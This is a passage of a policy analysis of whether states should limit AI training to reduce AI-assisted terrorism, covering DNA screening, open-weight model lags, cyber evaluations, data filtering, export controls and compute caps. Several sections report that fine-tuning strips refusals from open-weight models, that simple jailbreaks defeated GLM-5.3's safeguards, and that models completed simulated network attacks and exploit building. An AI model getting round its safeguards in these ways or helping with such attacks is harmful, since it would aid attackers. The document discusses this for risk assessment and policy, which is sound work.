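Suppose, with invented numbers, that biological attacks make up 80 per cent of H, that 60 per cent of that harm comes from attacks that require ordering synthetic DNA, and that screening stops 80 per cent of those attacks. Screening alone removes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 38 per cent, of H. If safeguards on closed models independently remove 75 per cent of the harm, the two together remove about 85 per cent. Without the safeguards, d falls back to about 0.38.

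Governments could raise that figure without limiting anyone's AI training by making screening compulsory for all suppliers, bringing older benchtop machines under the rules, and extending customer checks to laboratories for hire. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND researchers recommend such controls on materials alongside early detection of misuse and better preparation for outbreaks, which would also limit the harm from natural epidemics. A state trying to reduce the risk of terrorism would have good reason to fund all of these measures before giving up stronger models, because they cost less and would still work against people using existing models.

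## What changes when model weights are published?

DNA screening works just as well after a developer publishes a model's weights, but most safeguards on closed models stop working. Premise 3 then relies mostly on controls over materials.

### What a release takes away

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers. Training builds refusals into the weights, but further training can undo them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites UK government tests in which this took minutes. Only one person has to do it, since anyone can republish the altered copy. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot test by a counter-terrorism organisation that found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on altered open-weight models. A model without guardrails may still give poor advice, but it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

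Once a model's weights are published, a terrorist can run it on a private machine, where nobody else sees the questions. The developer then has no account to close and can't give the police a lead.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. In June 2026 the US government got Fable 5 withdrawn from every user within hours, but no government could do that to a model that thousands of people have already copied. Model-sharing platforms can delete their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

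The amount of hardware needed to run the largest models gives some protection against misuse. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Most people would have to rent a copy from a hosting company, which could choose to watch for misuse much as a closed developer does. But smaller models keep catching up. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year.

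Publishing weights makes the problem of the least guarded model much worse. A government can press a closed developer with poor safeguards to improve them, and the improvement reaches every user at once. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the release, and its competitors' restraint no longer protects anyone from that model's abilities.

### How far open-weight models trail

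While open-weight models are weaker than closed ones, safeguards on closed models still keep some capabilities from terrorists. How long they do so depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Researchers measure this lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested each model on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the network attacks, it matched only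 Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

Others have measured the lag in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Two more recent estimates are Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores.

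| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
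| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report. It was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had committed to before seeing any results. Some of CAISI's tests had never been public, so developers could not have prepared a model for them. Estimates based on well-known public tests may therefore understate the lag. UK AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

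It is also unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. UK AISI saw it narrow on cyber tasks, but Epoch AI estimated the general lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag on cyber tasks.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, which matters most, and UK AISI warns against extending its own figure to other abilities. The available evidence suggests a short lag. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, o3, on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. At that point o3 was four months old, and it was one of the models that participants used in both 2025 uplift trials. On a set of difficult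 science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent in CAISI's tests, against 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83 for Mythos Preview. But those problems include physics and chemistry, and no exam can show whether a novice would do better in a laboratory with a model's help.

### What testers found in the leading models

The most detailed results concern hacking. Kimi K3 became available through Moonshot's service on 16 July 2026, and the company published the weights soon afterwards. The British and American institutes tested the model together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit real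 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could finish some attacks that had defeated GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in a harder set.

In one of ten attempts, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack. If attempts are independent, ten of them have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. With published weights, no developer can notice the failures and close the account. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so a real attacker would probably get fewer chances.

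The comparison is a poor guide to what a terrorist can get, because the testers had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests, and UK AISI's testers found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals hardly slowed them down. An open-weight model can be clearly weaker than Mythos and still be the most helpful hacking assistant a stranger can obtain. One long attempt at the network attack also cost less with open-weight models, at roughly $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

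CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an obviously malicious purpose, even when testers used well-known jailbreaks. But the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating its purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It calls these results a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because it tested the model with its refusals intact.

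By September Z.ai had replaced it with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, and so still fell slightly short of Mythos Preview.

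When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix is public for a while before users receive it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, and tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers deliberately trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking before they released it. This is a much better test for an open-weight model than asking whether it refuses, since refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High"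 threshold. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help that open-weight models already gave, and released it. (The researchers had not put the rival models through the same hostile training, so even that small increase may be an overestimate.)

OpenAI judged a release by the harm it would add to what was already available. This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent one. The standard is less reassuring as a rule for a whole industry, because small increases compound. If ten successive releases each make the best available open-weight model 5 per cent more helpful to an attacker, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model is 63 per cent more helpful than the best one available before the first release.

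### What a six-month lag does to premise 3

Suppose a closed developer trains a model in January 2027 that could substantially help a terrorist make a pandemic pathogen, and its safeguards work perfectly. If open-weight models trail by six months and their developers don't remove this capability, anyone can download an equivalent in July. The safeguards will then have delayed general access by six months.

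If harm is spread evenly over five years, safeguards that stop 75 per cent of it during a six-month delay would prevent about 7.5 per cent of the total, because the delay covers a tenth of the period. The figure is about 4 per cent for a three-month delay and 10 per cent for an eight-month one. Under the invented numbers used for DNA screening, screening alone removed 38 per cent of H, and screening and safeguards together removed about 85 per cent. If safeguards prevent only 7.5 per cent, the harm left over rises from about 15 to 57 per cent of H, nearly four times as much. The benefit of a cap that removed a fixed share of this remaining harm would rise in proportion, but the share would probably be lower, because a cap can't withdraw models that are already public.

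This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Many criminals are careless, and a terrorist who could use an open-weight model may still type a question into ChatGPT and attract attention. A closed model may also be easier to use. Whenever more capable models are developed, the best will remain closed for a while, so attackers without access to closed models will stay about half a year behind.

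Six months of preparation helps defenders a lot in computer security, but much less in biology. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared, and a company can often repair a flaw in days. Against a biological threat, governments could use the time to stockpile some equipment and tighten some rules, but they could not develop, test and manufacture a vaccine against a disease that nobody has yet designed.

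### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, the obvious remedy is to publish a model that never learned the knowledge a terrorist would need to build a weapon. Most safeguards instead train a model to withhold knowledge it already has.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. These models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats but showed no loss in unrelated subjects.

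They then attacked their own models by training them on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after a model had learned the material, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify co-author Stephen Casper's statement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" (quoted in University of Oxford, 2025). By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, the attack used about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of what the Scher draft would let anyone use without permission. An attacker with more computing power and text might do better.

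Filtering's more basic weakness was that a filtered model could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it with the question, as a search engine might. Open-weight models are getting good at searching. Zhang notes that one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the best results of any model at searching and browsing when it came out in January 2026. Filtering should still help against novices, who may not know what to search for, and against requests for practical knowledge that nobody has written down in one place.

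The method may also work less well on models trained on DNA or proteins. Boyi Wei and twelve co-authors (2025) tested biological models whose developers had left out data on dangerous viruses. In some cases further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge, and some of it seemed to be in the models before that training. One likely reason is that dangerous viruses share much of their biology with harmless relatives, so a model can learn a good deal about the dangerous ones from data on the harmless ones.

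Nobody has shown publicly how well filtering works at the scale of a leading model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and a larger model may be better at inferring information that was filtered out of its training data. A developer could filter out much of virology and still sell a good programming assistant, but filtering is poorly suited to preventing help with hacking, because finding flaws in software uses the same skills as writing and repairing it.

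In modular training, a newer idea, the developer tries to confine a dangerous subject to a separate part of the model, which it can remove before publishing the rest. If this worked, one training run could produce both a full model for vetted biologists and a safer one for everyone else, whereas filtering would require two. AE Studio, an American technology company, has studied the method with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the research promising in July 2026 but gave no figures. The method would have to pass the same tests as filtering, including hostile training and information from a search engine. It could also fail if some of the dangerous knowledge ends up in the parts that remain.

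Developers have little commercial incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and it is unclear how effective such safeguards will ultimately be, according to the survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Filtering makes a model less useful to drug companies, and the developer gets no credit for attacks this prevents.

Filtering also protects the public only if every leading open-weight developer does it well. If there are five such developers and each has an 80 per cent chance of filtering well, the chance that all five do is about 33 per cent.

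### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed the American AI industry because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distilling American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety arguments to protect its business.

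The signatories argued that open weights spread the economic benefits of AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called them a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He agreed with much of the letter, including its economic case. He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorism, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This seems plainly right, since forbidding a bank in Ohio to use Kimi K3 would leave the file available to everyone else.

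He disagreed about safety because he thought open-weight models might be riskier than closed ones. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, both open and closed, and to use the results to decide whether a particular open model was too dangerous. He also doubted that defenders would have the advantage, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into production.

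The letter's claim about defenders has some support in computer security. In July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. After a wave of serious software flaws was revealed in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, concluded that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, but also saw the rush of people and money into repairs as a sign that the system was working.

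The defenders' advantage is much harder to believe in for biology. A laboratory can use an open-weight model to design a vaccine, but a company can't deliver it to everyone overnight, as it can send a repair to every browser. Amodei's fear depends on a model that can get a small group past the practical difficulties of laboratory work, which the models in the 2025 trial mostly failed to do for novices. It also depends on easy access to materials, which compulsory DNA screening would restrict. The danger he describes may come with later models, and a developer has to judge it before releasing the weights.

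Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But these interests don't determine whether either side's argument is sound, and self-interest alone doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed the letter.

Amodei also thought that limited cooperation with China to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons might be possible, because China would benefit too. That fits what Chinese scholars and diplomats have said about non-state actors. But China would give up more by cooperating on open weights than on DNA screening. Its companies publish many of the best open-weight models and win users abroad by doing so, so a rule that delayed or weakened those releases would hurt China more than the United States.

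### Could restricting access reduce safety?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move the danger to places that are harder to monitor. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. For most other countries, open-weight models are the only advanced AI they can run and adapt themselves. If the large powers restrict these models, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, informal copies and foreign services that nobody audits.

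The evidence for this displacement comes mostly from other cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but they are weak evidence about terrorists, who would avoid a supervised service in any case.

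The argument is stronger when it is about who publishes. If only the United States stopped its companies from releasing weights, users everywhere would rely more on Chinese models, which CAISI's tests suggest refuse requests less often. A small American laboratory that wanted a private model would have to use a foreign one or go without.

Gomes also points out that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. Researchers have weakened these models' refusals through the customisation services that developers sell. However, the developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's training data, test the resulting model and shut the service down.

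Closing models would also hinder safety research. UK AISI says that some of its work needs access to weights, which lets researchers examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Organisations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model without sending anything to its developer, and they can rely on it remaining available. Hospitals and security teams that had built their defences on Fable 5 would have lost access to it without warning in June.

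Most of these benefits come from models that have no dangerous abilities, or from dangerous models used only by a few trusted researchers. A virology laboratory or a government institute could study a hazardous model's weights under tight security without publishing them. The case against restricting access is therefore strong for ordinary open-weight models but much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

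## If weights will be published, should states limit release, data or compute?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous one from terrorists has to act before the release. It could cap training compute, require developers to pass a safety test before they publish, restrict the biological data that models learn from, or keep advanced chips from developers it doesn't trust. Before choosing, a state needs to know what each limit would stop, what drawbacks it would have, and how to tell whether a rival was complying.

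### Testing or licensing before release

A release rule interferes least with AI development. A developer can train any model and sell online access to it, but has to show that the model isn't too dangerous before publishing the weights. If the weights stay unpublished, the state can still use the model in its own hospitals and intelligence agencies.

American policy moved partly toward limiting release in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the release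 of GPT-5.6 at its request.

Amodei argued in June that the executive order should go further. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wrote that the world had to act "globally and collectively", and that the release of models that fail these tests should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Reversal does not work for open weights, so their release would have to be blocked in advance.

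In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. None of the three had become law.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks, though some companies want them left alone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues against treating "open" and "closed" as the only choices. One option in between is to offer a model online first and publish the weights later if testers find nothing alarming. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3 in July, uploading the weights 11 days after the model's launch. British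 and American testers examined the model in that time but had no power to delay the upload.

If the United States acted alone, some users would switch to Chinese models. An article in Just Security warns that a general shutdown of American open-weight development would have this effect, but a test that stopped only the few models with dangerous abilities would drive away far fewer users.

Delaying release could also shrink the American lead over China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts that lead at about seven months, so a 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of it if Chinese developers had no similar wait. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks such leads are too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules, noting that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. American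 officials could answer that a short lead is a reason to guard every month of it. But a release rule needn't slow training or a government's own use of a model, so most of the lead would remain.

The tests are the weakest part of the rule. The laboratory trial of novices took a whole summer, so no regulator could run one like it in 30 days. Officials would have to rely on exams, red-teaming and hostile training like OpenAI's, which tries to bring out the worst a model can do. A mistaken decision to publish weights can't be reversed, and *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that some judgments may be wrong while dangerous capabilities remain hard to measure.

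A rival can easily check whether a country has published a model by downloading the weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without needing permission to enter a site in China. But this check is only possible after release, which is too late to prevent anything. For earlier warning, two governments could give each other's testers online access to a model before its weights are published.

### China's draft controls

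Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a release rule would achieve little without China. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson, quoted by Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, said that if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained such tools, they could harm both China's security and everyone else's. This reason closely fits the argument about terrorism. China's delegate had told the Security Council much the same in March, but the October draft attached the aim to a proposed rule.

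The draft rule, however, is very permissive towards open weights. It would require a licence to export models with more than two trillion parameters (weights), but it exempts models already published and would grant licences automatically for future open releases, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Xie and Huang report that developers would get approval more or less as soon as they applied. The ministry's explanation describes no safety test. A successor to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would therefore need a licence, but applying for one would only notify the government of the release, not make the model safer.

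Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft was announced, although the public could comment on it until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). GLM-5.3 was already available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It can build complete cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether a general model like this would count as a prohibited tool.

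The draft doesn't cover customers who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. For terrorism this is the right exemption, because the developer can still refuse and monitor those customers. But in the full answers published in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. This suggests that officials were also thinking about China's competitive position, since removing older technologies makes sense for protecting a lead, but a tool for attacking hospitals is still dangerous after a better one appears.

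Observers disagree about where Chinese policy is heading. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a sign that China may be shifting away from open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was only making clear that it could stop open releases. Thorbecke's reading fits the automatic licences best.

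Beijing has had good reasons to allow the publication of weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that publication lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, helps Chinese chipmakers tune their products to them, and wins users in poorer countries. It also gives the Chinese government and army copies that no foreign company can switch off. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* reasons that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, since few people have enough computing power to use such large models on a scale that threatens China. That may be true of large-scale automated hacking, but a terrorist with questions about a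 virus needs only one working copy and can rent the hardware to run it.

Chinese scholars have proposed much stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers publish basic models after filing paperwork, require a security assessment for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones closed. Huang Li would bar anyone from publishing weights that could help to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. A government worried about terrorism would write nearly the same rule. Neither scholar speaks for the state, but the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS reports that the options went as far as barring public release.

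China may also have less to lose now from stricter rules on releasing weights, because some of its laboratories had begun to keep their newest weights private by April. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* relays the view that these laboratories can't afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

### Why export controls on weights miss their target

In January 2025 the American government wrote a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad. Gomes explains that it excluded models whose weights were public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that developers could therefore avoid the control by publishing the weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang say that nothing has replaced it for published weights.

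The government's order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was also an export control, but it concerned access to models on Anthropic's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Borders are a poor chokepoint for files, as the encryption program PGP showed. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991, when American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and it spread abroad over the internet. Investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then, people all over the world had copies.

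Another article in Just Security points out that export controls also do little about terrorists at home. Such controls would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open release in any normal sense. A government willing to do that would do better to regulate publication directly, since the danger is the same wherever the user lives.

### Restricting dangerous biological data

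A model can't explain what it never learned, but the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested depends on each developer choosing to filter. A government could instead control who gets the data, as Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed in *Science* in February 2026. Their "biosecurity data levels" resemble the safety levels of laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, but a small part, such as measurements that connect a virus's genes with how easily it spreads, would be available only to approved researchers on secure systems.

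Such a rule protects the public even if a developer later publishes the model or someone steals it. It works best for data that nobody has collected yet, because published data has already been widely copied. Governments pay for many of the experiments that would produce new data, so they could attach conditions to the grants, as the American policy on DNA orders does. The rule would do nothing about hacking, and a user who already had the missing facts could still give them to the model.

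The economic cost would be small, because nearly every industry could train models as before. Researchers who study pathogens would bear most of it, especially those in countries or companies that found approval hard to get. Badly drafted controls can also increase the danger. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that existing American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be doing so. For example, if a rule treats a model's dangerous answer as controlled technology, a company might need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague trying to fix the problem.

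The Chinese draft has a different kind of data rule, which would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. The state considers both categories sensitive, but reports of the draft don't single out pathogens. Still, the draft shows that a major government is prepared to regulate models by the content of their training data, which a limit based on FLOP count can't do.

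Limits on training data are difficult to verify because nobody can find every hidden copy of a dataset. Scher lists reviews of training data among the ways to check an AI agreement, but inspectors would have to search an enormous quantity of text and laboratory results, some of it secret. A rival state could question the finished model and see how readily further training revealed the missing knowledge, but it would learn nothing about models the other state kept to itself.

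This matters less for data controls than it would for a compute cap. If China secretly kept dangerous virus data on a military server, the United States would have reason to worry about Chinese weapons, but American controls would still keep American data out of models that terrorists could download. Each state gains from its own restrictions, as it does from screening its own DNA orders.

### Capping compute

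A compute cap covers every new model above the limit, whether the developer plans to publish it, sell access to it or use it in secret. It also works without an agreed test for dangerous abilities. But the state loses the whole model, including its uses in medicine, business and war. Better training methods also gradually let developers reach the same abilities below the limit.

The clearest advantage of a compute cap is in verification. Scher observes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A dataset or a training method fits on a small drive, but a large training run needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show the buildings but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so states would still need people on site.

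As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the plants' own government, and a cap between rival states would need foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, Scher notes, and it adds little confidence if governments are afraid to use it.

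### Denying chips

One state can deny chips to another without any agreement. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, which limits the size of the models that Chinese companies can train and then publish. *Sharper* (CNAS, 2026) distinguishes between restricting chips, which limits what China can acquire now, and restricting the machines that make chips, which limits what it can produce for years.

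Chip denial has probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But the policy has not kept strong open-weight models off the internet, and the best of them trail the frontier by only months.

Limiting China's access to chips may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights. Cheung and Wang regard open weights as partly a response to the chip shortage, because outside developers improve a published model at their own expense. If they are right, the policy makes the best Chinese models somewhat weaker but more likely to be public. That would help terrorists, for whom a slightly weaker model without monitoring is more useful than a better one whose provider reports suspicious customers.

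No plausible chip control would stop terrorists from using published weights, because running a model takes few chips, and they can rent those. Tracking chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would matter more if a terrorist group tried to train its own large model, but no group is known to have tried.

A country that refuses to export chips loses sales and goodwill. Trump has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which suggests that his government will loosen some restrictions for money. American supporters of chip controls mostly want to stay ahead of China. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, for instance, calls compute the deciding factor as the two countries' models approach parity. China has made no promise under these controls, so there is no Chinese commitment to verify, and the American government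 has to catch smugglers instead. It also has to ask for Chinese cooperation against terrorists while trying to hold back Chinese industry.

### Which promises need the most checking

| Limit | What it would stop | Main cost to the state | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Publication of models that fail | Delay, and users lost to countries without the rule | Download published weights, though only after release |
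| Control of biological data | Models learning rare facts about dangerous pathogens | Slower work for researchers without approval | Question finished models; hidden datasets are almost impossible to find |
| Compute cap | Every new model above the limit | The value of those models | Inspect data centres and track chips |
| Denial of chips | Large training runs by the developers denied | Lost sales and worse relations | Nothing to check, because only one side acts |

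Compute is the easiest of these to find and measure, but a state also has to consider what another state would gain by cheating. If China secretly broke a compute cap, it might get a militarily decisive model that the United States lacked. But if it let a company break a release rule, Americans could download the same model that day, so China would gain some foreign users but no secret advantage. The United States could therefore accept much weaker verification of a release rule than of a cap, as long as it trusted China to prevent most releases.

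### When a cap would pay for itself

A cap is worth its cost to a state, as a measure against terrorism alone, when

r × D × (1 − s) × c > K

Here r is the chance in any one year of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack, and D is the damage the attack would do. Downstream measures remove a share s of the risk, and the cap removes a share c of what remains. K is the cap's yearly cost. (This is the same calculation as c × (1 − d) × H, with H split into r × D and with s in place of d.)

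Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is $10 trillion, c is 0.3 and K is $50 billion. Damage of $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths if each death counts as a loss of $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use. The break-even value of r, above which the cap is worth having, is K / (D × (1 − s) × c).

| Share of risk that downstream measures remove (s) | Break-even yearly chance of attack (r) | Equivalent to one attack every |
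|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.3% | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 30 years |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 48 years |

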